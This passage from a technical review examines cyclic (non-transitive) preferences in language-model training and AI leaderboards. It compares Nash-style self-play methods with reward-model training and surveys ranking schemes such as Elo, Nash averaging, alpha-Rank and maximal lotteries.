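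This result is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of games. Each rating band averages over many players, so it doesn't represent a style. Neighbouring bands are almost evenly matched, so chance can decide which one comes out ahead and create a cycle. Where two bands had no games between them, the researchers used the Elo prediction, which can't produce cycles. Such gaps are more likely at extreme ratings, which could by itself make the middle ratings look more cyclic.

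Sanjaya and colleagues also note that most players are rated between 1300 and 1700, and suggest that cycles keep them stuck there. But Lichess, the larger site, starts every new player at 1500, which would put many players in that range even without cycles.

### Populations in language-model training

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses a language model to generate the policies that a PSRO-style method adds to its population.

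*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trains a language model on a 50-round game between a seeker and a hider. In one run, performance rose and fell across six saved versions. The run gathered all its games in advance against one frozen copy of the model, so the opponent never changed and the fluctuation is not evidence of the cycling described above. The final version gained about 27 points a match against one simple opponent but lost 10 to 12 points a match against GPT-5.4. A later run replaced the frozen opponent with the newest version after every 75 updates, but only for three rounds, which is too few to reveal much about cycling.

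*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trains a pool of language models against one another. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, no model dominated the pool, and about 41% of contests were draws. These results are compatible with cycles but don't show that any occurred. Four ways of choosing opponents were tested, with scores ranging from 0.861 for concentrating on the hardest opponents to 0.878 for gradually shifting towards harder ones. Training a single model scored 0.857. The gaps are small, and the default method ran for eight rounds while the other three ran for two.

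Most of the preference-training methods in the previous two sections keep one policy and one reference policy instead of a population. Nash-MD blends the two to make its opponent. A few methods, such as SPO and Direct Nash Optimization, also keep some past outputs, which take far less storage than past models.

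## How the methods compare with reward-model training

If cycles in raters' preferences matter in practice, a policy trained towards an equilibrium should beat one trained on a reward. Researchers have tested this on simulated robots, text summaries and chat prompts, and the equilibrium methods often do better. But most of these comparisons change the loss, the data and the preference model together. When mainly the preference model changes, the gain from representing cycles is small or negative.

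### Control tasks with simulated raters

The clearest support for the theory comes from a 2024 experiment by Swamy and colleagues on a problem with a known answer. They mixed three simulated groups of raters in varying proportions. Each group ranked three options consistently, but the combined preferences were cyclic. Their self-play algorithm, SPO, reached the von Neumann winner almost exactly. As a baseline, they trained a policy with a Bradley-Terry reward model that they kept refitting on fresh comparisons. They had suggested that frequent refitting might bring reward-based training close to the winner on average, but the final policy typically settled on a single option.

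Their other comparisons used preferences without cycles:

| How the simulated rater judged two runs | SPO against the reward model |
|---|---|
| The run with the higher true reward wins | As good or better |
| The same, with some verdicts flipped at random | As good on some tasks, noticeably worse on others |
| High reward wins, but only if the last quarter of the run earns less than a limit | Better |

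When verdicts are noisy, the reward model has an advantage because it averages over many comparisons, while SPO rewards each run directly with the verdicts it receives. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might remove this advantage.

In the last task, an agent that earns reward at a steady rate can collect at most four times the limit. To collect more, it has to earn quickly at first and then slow down. SPO consistently exceeded four times the limit, but the reward-model baseline often did not. The baseline assigned a reward to each moment from the current state and action alone, which makes it hard to express a rule about one part of the run. SPO has an advantage here because it judges whole runs, and it would keep that advantage even if every rater were perfectly consistent.

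Both methods could query the simulated rater throughout training. When Swamy and colleagues froze the reward model partway through, its results consistently got worse, so new comparisons help reward-based training too.

### Nash learning on text summaries

Another early result comes from Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who ran the first test of this kind on a language model. All their policies started from the same T5X-L model, already fine-tuned to summarize. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. The preference model agreed with raters on about 78% of held-out comparisons, and the reward model on about 76%.

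Each policy then trained for 10,000 steps. The Nash-MD policies played against a blend of the current policy and the starting policy. Giving the starting policy no weight in the blend is plain self-play, and giving it full weight is best response. PaLM 2 Large, a bigger Google model, judged each pair of policies on 2,000 samples, which gives an error of at most 2.3 percentage points either way.

The last column below shows each policy's result against its strongest rival among the 13 other policies in the experiment. This is the closest available measure of what a von Neumann winner is supposed to guarantee.

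| Policy | Weight of the starting policy in the opponent | Win rate against the reward-trained policy | Win rate against its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0% | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| Nash-MD | 12.5% | 59.8% | 53.0% |
| Nash-MD | 25% | 51.9% | 42.5% |
| Nash-MD | 37.5% | 56.1% | 47.0% |
| Nash-MD | 50% | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| Nash-MD | 62.5% | 43.6% | 36.2% |
| Nash-MD | 75% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
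| Best response | 100% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Reward-trained | none | 50% | 40.2% |

The best Nash-MD policy beat every other policy, but only two of the six Nash-MD settings beat the reward-trained policy by more than the error. The 59.8% is the highest of six results from the same judge, so it probably overstates the advantage slightly.

The best-response policy, trained against a fixed opponent, beat the starting policy 94.3% of the time but lost to every other trained policy. Munos and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the preference model's predictions for that one opponent. Win rates against the starting policy hardly separate the methods, since every trained policy scored between 94% and 99%, with the reward-trained policy highest at 99.0%.

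The result also depended on the judge. When Munos and colleagues scored the same policies with the preference model used in training, including its KL penalty, self-play beat the reward-trained policy 74.1% of the time. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the figure was 48.9%, so some of the apparent gain was specific to the training objective.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" does not claim that Nash learning is superior to reward-model training. The two approaches depend on different learned models, whose quality affects the result, and the experiment, which the paper describes as a proof of concept, used one set of hyperparameters for all the Nash methods.

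Their table does contain cycles among the policies. The reward-trained policy beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat a policy with averaged parameters 51.2% of the time, and that policy beat the reward-trained one 51.0% of the time. All the cycles involve margins this small, which are well within the error.

### SPPO against iterative DPO and IPO

Wu and colleagues applied the approach to chat models in 2024 with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO). They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and trained for three rounds on about 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the model generated five responses to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them, and training used the best and the worst. PairRM takes two responses as input together, so it can represent cyclic preferences.

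They also ran iterative DPO and IPO with the same prompts and the same preference model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent. The starting model scored 17.1%.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
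| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |

(The paper's text gives 25.45% for IPO, which doesn't match any IPO figure in its table.) With a stronger starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the score from 22.9% to 38.77% in three rounds.

After one round, the three methods are within about a point of each other. SPPO then takes the lead because it keeps improving while the others stall or decline. With PairRM as the judge, each round of every method beat the previous one, and the final IPO policy beat the final SPPO policy. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments did not match these results. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers.

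SPPO's lead over DPO shrinks against a better-tuned baseline. The company Snorkel had already released a model trained with three rounds of DPO from the same starting point, using the same preference model. Its length-controlled win rate was 26.4%, against 28.5% for SPPO. That gap is slightly larger than the standard error of a win rate near 30% on 805 prompts, which is about 1.6 points. The raw win rates were also close, at 30.2% for Snorkel and 31.0% for SPPO, though Snorkel's answers were about a quarter longer.

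SPPO kept more of the model's general ability than IPO or DPO. The starting model averaged 65.7 across six knowledge and reasoning tests. After three rounds of training, the average was 66.4 with SPPO, 64.7 with IPO and 64.5 with DPO. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 41.9% to 32.3% with DPO and rose slightly to 42.7% with SPPO.

Handling cycles cannot easily explain these differences, because all three methods learned from the same preference model. The losses differ in two other ways. SPPO trains on estimated win probabilities, whereas the DPO and IPO baselines treat the better response as a certain winner. SPPO also sets a target for each response separately, whereas DPO and IPO constrain only the gap between two responses. The experiment does not show which of these matters more.

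In an ablation more directly relevant to cycles, Wu and colleagues estimated each win rate from only the two responses kept for training instead of all five. A cycle among the five could then affect which two were kept, but not the training targets. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 28.3%, compared with 28.5% when they used all five.

These runs also differ greatly from the algorithm in the convergence theorem, which needs small steps and many rounds. Wu and colleagues used a step size η of 1,000. If a response wins 60% of the time, the target change in its log-probability is then 100, which would make the response e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Training stops long before reaching such a target, so the step size acts more like a weight on the win rate than a step in the multiplicative update.

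### Replacing the reward model with a cyclic one

To test whether cycles matter, one can keep the training algorithm and change only the model that supplies the preferences. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2025 with the General Preference Model (GPM), starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained Bradley-Terry (BT) and GPM models of 2 and 8 billion parameters, and used each with both SPPO and their own method, General Preference Optimization (GPO). The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 23.1%. After three rounds:

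| Preference model size and algorithm | Length-controlled, BT | Length-controlled, GPM | Raw, BT | Raw, GPM | Length, BT | Length, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 40.01% | 36.06% | 42.12% | 45.61% | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 42.21% | 37.74% | 44.20% | 48.25% | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 42.55% | 39.45% | 40.92% | 41.64% | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 40.37% | 38.98% | 38.56% | 41.54% | 1,969 | 3,249 |

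GPM raises the raw win rate in all four settings and lowers the length-controlled one in all four. Its answers are 17% to 65% longer. Zhang and colleagues highlight the raw figures, on which GPM wins in every round. On the length-controlled figures, it was ahead in only two of twelve comparisons, both in the first round. (They label the lengths as tokens, but the numbers match the character counts of Wu and colleagues for the same starting model.)

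The raw gain would be real if users liked long answers as much as the judge does. Even then, it would be weak evidence about cycles, because a preference for length is transitive and a scalar reward can represent it. With the larger preference models, GPO's third-round policies scored slightly lower than SPPO's on both measures, although Zhang and colleagues state that GPO consistently outperforms SPPO.

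Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026, using SPPO throughout and varying the preference model. They also found that GPM led to longer answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the policy trained with a 2B Bradley-Terry model won 40.9% of the time and the one trained with GPM won 42.1%, a difference of about six prompts.

Their own preference model, which adds a Bradley-Terry reward to a GPM score, did better, especially with a new training schedule called Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO). DSPPO changes the preference score from round to round. In round t it uses

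(1 + 1/√t) × (reward part) + (1 − 1/√t) × (cyclic part)

With the 2B preference model, this reached 46.8% on Arena-Hard. Its length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.75%, 1.75 points higher than ordinary SPPO with the same preference model. The AlpacaEval judge was GPT-4o-mini, so these scores are not comparable with those in the other papers.

The schedule makes it harder to attribute the improvement to cycles. The cyclic part has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the reward part has weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58. The first round trains on a scalar reward alone, and the cyclic part never reaches half its nominal weight. Huang and colleagues present this as a curriculum that establishes overall quality before adding finer distinctions, but the schedule is at least as consistent with cycles being a minor or noisy part of the signal. Results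 with the 8B preference model were also mixed. After two rounds, ordinary SPPO scored 8.42 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, while DSPPO scored 8.14.

A second experiment used the same setup with a stronger model, Gemma-2-9B-it, which started at 38.4% on AlpacaEval. SPPO with a Bradley-Terry reward, which cannot represent a cycle, raised this to 48.8%, and the full method raised it to 52.2%. The Bradley-Terry version achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain.

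### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

Umer and colleagues (2026) report the largest advantage over reward-model training. Their method, GPRL, keeps GPM's planes separate until it has normalized each one. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0. GRPO, the same kind of online reinforcement learning, reached 41.92% with a Bradley-Terry reward. Both figures come from the third epoch, when the GRPO policy had already passed its peak, so the gap would be smaller for a developer who kept the best saved version.

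Their ablations are more informative than the headline number. All the figures are length-controlled win rates:

| Training signal | 2B preference model | 8B preference model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward | 39.87% | 41.92% |
| GPRL, one plane | 39.92% | 44.21% |
| GPRL, two planes | 47.30% | 51.86% |
| GPRL, three planes | 51.08% | 56.51% |
| GPRL, six planes | 49.81% | 55.74% |
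| GPRL, three planes normalized together | 47.13% | 52.34% |

One plane can represent a cycle of three responses, but moving from a Bradley-Terry reward to one plane gained nothing with the 2B model and 2.3 points with the 8B model. Nearly all the improvement comes from the next two planes. Each of these can represent a cycle of its own, but it also gives the model another way to score ordinary qualities such as accuracy. Normalizing the planes separately adds about four points. Several scalar rewards, normalized in the same way, might produce much of the same gain, but the ablations don't include that comparison.

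Umer and colleagues credit their drift controller with another 3.7 points at 8B after three epochs. This is hard to reconcile with their measurements without it, in which drift ended below the level at which the controller acts (see the section on self-play).

Shorter answers explain part of GPRL's advantage over the earlier GPM methods. GPRL's raw win rate with the 8B model is 48.3%, the same as for GPO with the 2B GPM. But its answers average 1,600 characters, compared with 2,582 for GPO, so the length adjustment strongly favours GPRL. Writing equally good answers in fewer words is an improvement, but it has no obvious connection with cyclic preferences.

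A score above 50% on AlpacaEval means that, after an adjustment for length, the judge preferred an 8-billion-parameter model to GPT-4 Turbo. On a newer version of Arena-Hard, the same model, trained with GPRL, won only 1.3% of the time against an older GPT-4. The GRPO model won 0.8%, a difference of two or three prompts out of 500. On MT-Bench, GPRL scored 8.33 and GRPO 7.69. AlpacaEval scores therefore seem to reflect style on everyday prompts more than overall ability.

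### Cycles or better training

Most of the measured improvement does not require cyclic preferences. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, SPPO and GPO with a Bradley-Terry reward raised the length-controlled win rate from 23% to 40–43%. INPO also improved with feedback from a reward model in the exploration experiment of Nan and colleagues. These methods are designed to approach an equilibrium, but the preferences they trained on had a single best response to each prompt. Their contribution in these experiments was several rounds of training on fresh responses from the current policy, with a loss that remained stable.

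Standard benchmarks are also poorly suited to detecting a benefit from handling cycles. AlpacaEval measures the win rate against one fixed opponent, while the von Neumann winner maximizes the win rate against the strongest opponent. In the running example, the von Neumann winner wins 50% of the time whether the benchmark's opponent always answers a or always answers b. A policy that always answers c wins 90% of the time against the first opponent and 30% against the second. Finding the equilibrium could therefore raise or lower a benchmark score, depending on the opponent.

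A better test would train a new opponent against each finished policy and measure how often the opponent wins. The table in Munos and colleagues' paper approximates this with 13 existing opponents. The best Nash-MD policy held up better against them than the reward-trained policy, but none of them was trained specifically to exploit it, and the table contains no clear cycle that an equilibrium method could take advantage of.

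The possible benefit also depends on how common cycles are. In the first section, five-person panels produced a majority cycle for 6% of sets of four AI-generated images. Suppose 6% of prompts had a cycle as strong as the one in the running example, and a reward-trained policy answered c on those prompts and gave the best response on all others. An opponent that answered b on the cyclic prompts and copied the policy elsewhere would win

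0.06 × 70% + 0.94 × 50% = 51.2%

of the time. That loss of 1.2 points is smaller than the standard error of a typical AlpacaEval score, about 1.7 points. If half of all prompts had such cycles, the same opponent would win 60% of the time, which any of these experiments could detect.

The 6% is only a rough guide for language models, because of the panel noise and the small number of items described in the first section. For training, the relevant rate counts only cycles that include the best responses to a prompt, since other cycles don't change the equilibrium.

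## Ranking AI models and agents when head-to-head results are cyclic

Leaderboards for finished AI models, like reward models, rely on the assumption of transitivity. They reduce a table of head-to-head results to one number per model, which cannot represent a cycle.

### What an Elo rating hides

Most leaderboards use Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, or the closely related Bradley-Terry model. If models i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the predicted chance that i beats j is 1/(1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)), so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. After each match, the winner's Elo rating rises by η times 1 minus its predicted chance of winning, and the loser's falls by the same amount. η is usually 16 or 32. LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, instead fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once.

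The fitted ratings reproduce each model's average win rate, as the second section showed, but they can get individual pairs badly wrong. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an example from Go with two versions of the program AlphaGo, one using a policy network and the other a value network, and a rival program called Zen:

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
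|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong winner in two of the three matches. Multidimensional Elo, which has the same form as the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic preference model, gives each player a rating and a point in one or more planes, and uses both to predict results. It is better suited to predicting matches than to naming the best player, and extra copies of an agent can still change the ratings.

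Quentin Bertrand, Wojciech Czarnecki and Gauthier Gidel showed in 2023 that Elo, like a reward model, can misorder players even when there are no cycles. Suppose model X beats Y 55% of the time and Z 55% of the time, while Y beats Z 95% of the time. X beats both others more often than not, but Y has the higher average win rate (70% against 55%). If every pair plays equally often, Elo rates Y about 77 points above X.

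The ratings also depend on which opponents are in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* considers three agents where A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.52 and A beats C with probability 0.9. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo's predicted probability that A beats C falls to about 0.63.

A weak opponent can even change the leader. Suppose the running example's a, b and c are AI models, and a fourth model, d, loses to all of them:

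| Win rate of the row model | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| **b** | 40% | | 70% | 90% |
| **c** | 90% | 30% | | 60% |
| **d** | 40% | 10% | 40% | |

Without d, the Elo ratings are −72 for a, 24 for b and 48 for c. With d, they are −36, 93 and 56, so b overtakes c only because it beats d, the weakest model, by more than c does.

### Cycles in AI judges' verdicts

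Many leaderboards replace human voters with a language model, and some, such as AlpacaEval, compare every model with one fixed baseline.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how far such rankings depend on the baseline. They had a judge compare 20 models' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts in pairs, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 4% to 8% of prompts gave a non-transitive result, depending on which three models they compared. The rate was highest when all three were similar in quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo it was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. On more than 96% of prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed at least one of its three verdicts when the order of the answers changed.

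Averaging GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all the prompts produced no cycle among the 20 models, but the ranking still depended on which model was the baseline. Using each model in turn as the baseline gave 20 rankings, and only 20% of the models had the same position in all of them. On average, two of these rankings agreed on the position of 61% of the models. Since there were no cycles, this instability must come from close contests and from win rates that don't fit a single scale. The same thing happens with X, Y and Z, where Y ranks first when Z is the baseline, but X ranks first when X or Y is.

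Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model plays every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. They compared the resulting ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, LMArena's earlier name:

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena (Kendall) | The same, adjusted for answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 63.2% | 82.1% |
| Round robin | 68.4% | 86.3% |

With 190 pairs of models, the rise from 82.1% to 86.3% means the tournament put four more pairs in the same order as the Arena. Adjusting for length helped much more than changing the tournament. The comparison can't show whether the method handles cycles well, because the Arena's ranking is a single ordering. The round robin averages over many opponents, which makes the ranking less dependent on any one of them.

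In a round robin, adding a model to a board of 20 takes 19 match-ups. Xu and colleagues cut this to five with a search that pairs the new model with models near its current estimated rating, and the results were almost as good.

How the judge reports its preference matters as much as which model does the judging. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the share of non-transitive triples on MT-Bench. Their judges saw each pair in both orders:

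| How the two orders combine | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Take a verdict from each order, then average | 2.2% | 21.8% |
| The same, with written reasoning first | 2.6% | 23.4% |
| Average the verdict probabilities, then decide | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| The same, with written reasoning first | 0.7% | 4.0% |

Averaging probabilities across the two presentation orders removes most of the smaller model's violations, because a strong preference in one order outweighs a weak one in the other. With plain verdicts, a disagreement between the two orders becomes a tie, and inconsistent ties count as violations. Most of these apparent cycles are therefore an artefact of the reporting method. Xu and colleagues also found that written reasoning increased non-transitive verdicts, even though it reduced the effect of presentation order.

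### Filtering out cycles and measuring consistency

A leaderboard can also leave out the prompts that produce the most cycles. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each of the 80 MT-Bench questions, and a judge compared 20 models on every version. The researchers counted the cycles of three and four models for each version, excluding cycles made entirely of ties. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons from the half of the versions in each subject with the fewest cycles.

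On a scale where 0 means identical to an Arena-based ranking and 1 means reversed, the average distance with GPT-5 as the judge was 0.056 with filtering, 0.068 with paraphrases but no filtering, and 0.073 with the original questions alone. With an open-weight judge, the figures were 0.070, 0.083 and 0.095. On humanities questions judged by GPT-5, however, filtering raised the distance from 0.044 to 0.061.

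The method assumes that cycles are errors. If a cycle reflects a real difference in what each model does well, filtering discards evidence that no single ranking fits the data. The assumption looks reasonable for this dataset, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to GPT-5's unfiltered verdicts predicted held-out comparisons slightly better than each pair's own observed win rate did. Any cycles in the table were therefore too weak or too noisy to help with prediction.

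Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure consistency without discarding anything. They use a coefficient that the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced to test human judges:

ζ = 1 − (number of cyclic triples) / (largest possible number of cyclic triples)

If model i beats s_i others, the number of cyclic triples among n models is n(n−1)(n−2)/6 minus the sum of s_i(s_i−1)/2. In the table with d, the models a, b and c win two matches each and d wins none, so the count is 4 − 3 = 1. The largest possible count for four models is 2, so ζ is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. When there are many models, ζ is close to 1 minus four times the share of triples that are cyclic. A judge who picks winners by coin flip makes about a quarter of triples cyclic, so ζ is near 0.

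A high ζ doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. If a judge picks a new random order for each run and decides every comparison by it, ζ is 1 but the rankings are unrelated between runs, while a judge that always gives the same cyclic verdicts has a low ζ and a perfectly stable ranking. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also measure agreement between runs. They asked language models to prioritize homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama was the most consistent within a run, and Qwen gave the most stable rankings between runs.

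### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, keeps the cyclic data and changes the opponent that every agent is rated against. It has three steps:

1. Convert each win rate to log-odds.
2. Solve the game with these payoffs. If it has several equilibria, choose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible.
3. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mix.

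The maximum-entropy rule selects a single equilibrium when the pool contains duplicates. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time (log-odds of 4.6). The equilibrium gives each agent 1/3, and all three ratings are 0. If an exact copy of C joins the pool, any split of C's 1/3 between the two copies is an equilibrium, and the maximum-entropy one gives each copy 1/6. The ratings stay at 0. A plain average of log-odds would give B 1.15 and A −1.15, because B now beats two copies of C and A loses to both.

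In the table with d, the equilibrium is the log-odds mix from the third section, with no weight on d. The other three models have a rating of 0 and d has a rating of −1.55, so adding d doesn't change the other models' ratings.

The method also applies to agents and tasks, with one player choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks hardest for them. When Balduzzi and colleagues used it on published scores for 20 agents, including a human, on 54 Atari games, the human tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that the games favour the skills of existing agents, so average scores had overstated how far machines had passed humans.

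*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* raises three objections to this version: it requires scores on different tasks to be comparable, its adversarial choice of tasks can discard most of the data, and its result can depend heavily on which agents take part.

### α-Rank and voting

α-Rank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the equilibrium with a model of evolution. Everyone in a population uses the same agent, and now and then a different agent tries to take over. Its chance of success grows with its payoff against the current one. An agent's score is the share of time that the population spends using it in the long run.

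When selection is very strong, only agents that beat the current one can replace it. In the table with d, c replaces a, b replaces c, and a replaces b, all at the same rate, so each gets a third. d never replaces a, b or c, so it gets 0. In this limit, the sizes of the majorities don't matter.

Voting methods treat each task as a voter who ranks the agents. They need only the order of the agents on each task, so nobody has to decide how many points in one game equal a point in another. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* compares nine voting rules on three properties: electing a Condorcet winner, ignoring clones, and keeping a result when two groups of tasks that agree on it are combined. Only maximal lotteries (von Neumann winners) have all three.

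A maximal lottery names winners but doesn't rank the rest. Iterated maximal lotteries rank everyone in tiers by removing the winners and solving the game again, as Nash clustering does, with margins as payoffs. The results for the four models are:

| Method | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | −36 | 93 | 56 | −113 |
| Nash averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.55 |
| α-Rank, strong selection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
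| Iterated maximal lotteries | First tier (29%) | First tier (57%) | First tier (14%) | Second tier |

Iterated maximal lotteries can still put an option in a lower tier than options it beats. In the five-option example from the second section, option 4, the Copeland winner, would be in the second tier, below two options that it beats 60% of the time.

### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works only for two players with opposed interests. With more players, or with interests that partly coincide, a game can have many equilibria with different payoffs, and there is no efficient general way to choose one. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies for all the players, and no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy.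 A strategy's deviation gain is the change in a player's average payoff from committing to it, so at equilibrium no gain is above 0.

The algorithm finds the distribution that minimizes the largest deviation gain. It records that gain as the rating of every strategy whose gain cannot be reduced further, fixes those ratings, and repeats the step for the remaining strategies. Each step is a linear program. The ratings are unique, and adding copies of a strategy does not change them. In a two-player zero-sum game, they equal the Nash averages up to a constant.

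Marris and colleagues applied this to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Two players each choose a language model, and a third chooses a task. A model's payoff is its score on the task minus the other model's score, and the task player's payoff is the size of that gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place. Each was strong on a different task, such as code generation for Claude and summarizing for Gemini.

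This result depends on the task player's payoff, which is a design choice. Rewarding large gaps between models gives weight to tasks that separate the top models, but a gap can also be large because a task is narrow or its scoring is noisy.

### Ties and sudden jumps

Equilibrium methods always give the same rating to every agent with positive weight in a zero-sum equilibrium. These ties are reasonable when the agents form a cycle, but a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better may learn only that both versions are in the top group.

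The ratings can also jump near a tie, as the von Neumann winner does. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if the measured log-odds are off by at most ε, the mix computed from them loses by at most ε, but there is no such bound on how much the mix itself or the ratings change. In one of their examples, agent 1 beats agent 2, and agent 2 beats agent 3, each about 82% of the time, while agents 1 and 3 are almost even. If agent 3 is slightly ahead of agent 1, there is a cycle and all three have a rating of 0. If agent 1 is slightly ahead, it gets all the weight in the mix and agent 2's rating drops to −1.5, although none of agent 2's results have changed.

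Some head-to-head results in real data are close. With 1,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so chance often determines which of two closely matched leading models comes out ahead. Small changes in win rates produce only small changes in Elo ratings.

### Robust lotteries

A lottery computed from everyone's votes can also serve some users badly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three models and two groups of users. By majorities of 80% on each pair, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 1 to model 3, and model 2 to model 3. By the same majorities, Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1.

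If 51% of users speak English, model 1 beats both other models in the combined data and the lottery gives it all the probability, even though it wins only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers. When the English-speaking share is 49%, the combined preferences form a cycle, and the lottery splits the probability almost evenly between models 1 and 3.

A robust lottery maximizes the lowest win rate over every opponent and a range of possible user populations. The range is set by a parameter ρ, the share of the population that may shift from some groups to others. At ρ = 0, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. At ρ = 1, any mix of groups is possible, so the lottery protects the worst-off group. Like the ordinary version, it can be found with a linear program.

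In the example with ρ = 1, the robust lottery chooses model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time. Its lowest win rate in either group is 40%, compared with 20% for model 1 alone. Model 2 loses to model 1 in both groups, but the lottery includes it because no other model beats model 3 among Spanish speakers. However, an opponent that always plays model 1 wins 60% of the time against the robust lottery in both groups, whereas no opponent could beat the ordinary lottery in the combined population.

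Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea on LMArena votes, grouped by prompt language. For the five pairs of models on which groups differed most, two randomly drawn groups disagreed about the winner 42% to 47% of the time. Non-English groups, for example, strongly preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Opus 4 Thinking, which is stronger overall. The ordinary lottery contained only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while in one comparison the robust lottery mixed Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

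On votes held out from the calculation, increasing ρ raised the win rate of the worst-off groups and modestly lowered that of the best-off groups. The gap between the win rates on the original and held-out votes shrank from about 6% to about 2%. The pattern was similar on the HUMAINE dataset, with raters grouped by ethnicity.

They also give a rule for setting ρ when the only uncertainty is the size of each group. With four groups and 10,000 votes, it gives a ρ of about 0.05 at 95% confidence, so a ρ near 1 reflects a decision to protect every group rather than uncertainty about group sizes. The rule treats each group's win rates as exact, although small groups have the noisiest data.

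When developers can tell which group a user belongs to, they don't need a shared lottery. A separate lottery for each language would guarantee every group a win rate of at least 50% against any single model, compared with 40% in the example. Developers can usually detect the language of a prompt, so the robust lottery makes more sense for differences they can't observe or prefer not to act on.

### One ranking or a set of winners

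A single ranking is easy to read, orders weak models as well as strong ones, and predicts the results of new match-ups. In the data so far, it loses little by ignoring cycles between language models. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among their 20 models, and the Bradley-Terry model predicted GPT-5's verdicts well. The more serious problems are that a single ranking depends on which opponents are in the pool and averages over users who disagree. A round robin reduces the first problem, but clones can still distort the ranking.

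A set of winners is harder to manipulate, because a developer gains nothing by entering many near-copies of a model. It also doesn't rank strong models that differ mainly in what they are good at. But it leaves the final choice to the user, and reversing one close result can change which models are in the set.

The two approaches often put the same model first. When one model beats every other, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the combined LMArena votes, the lottery contains only that model. The larger set appeared when Khalaf and colleagues separated users by language, so it came from disagreement between groups of users, not from a cycle in the overall results. A leaderboard that published win rates for each group would show this disagreement under either method.
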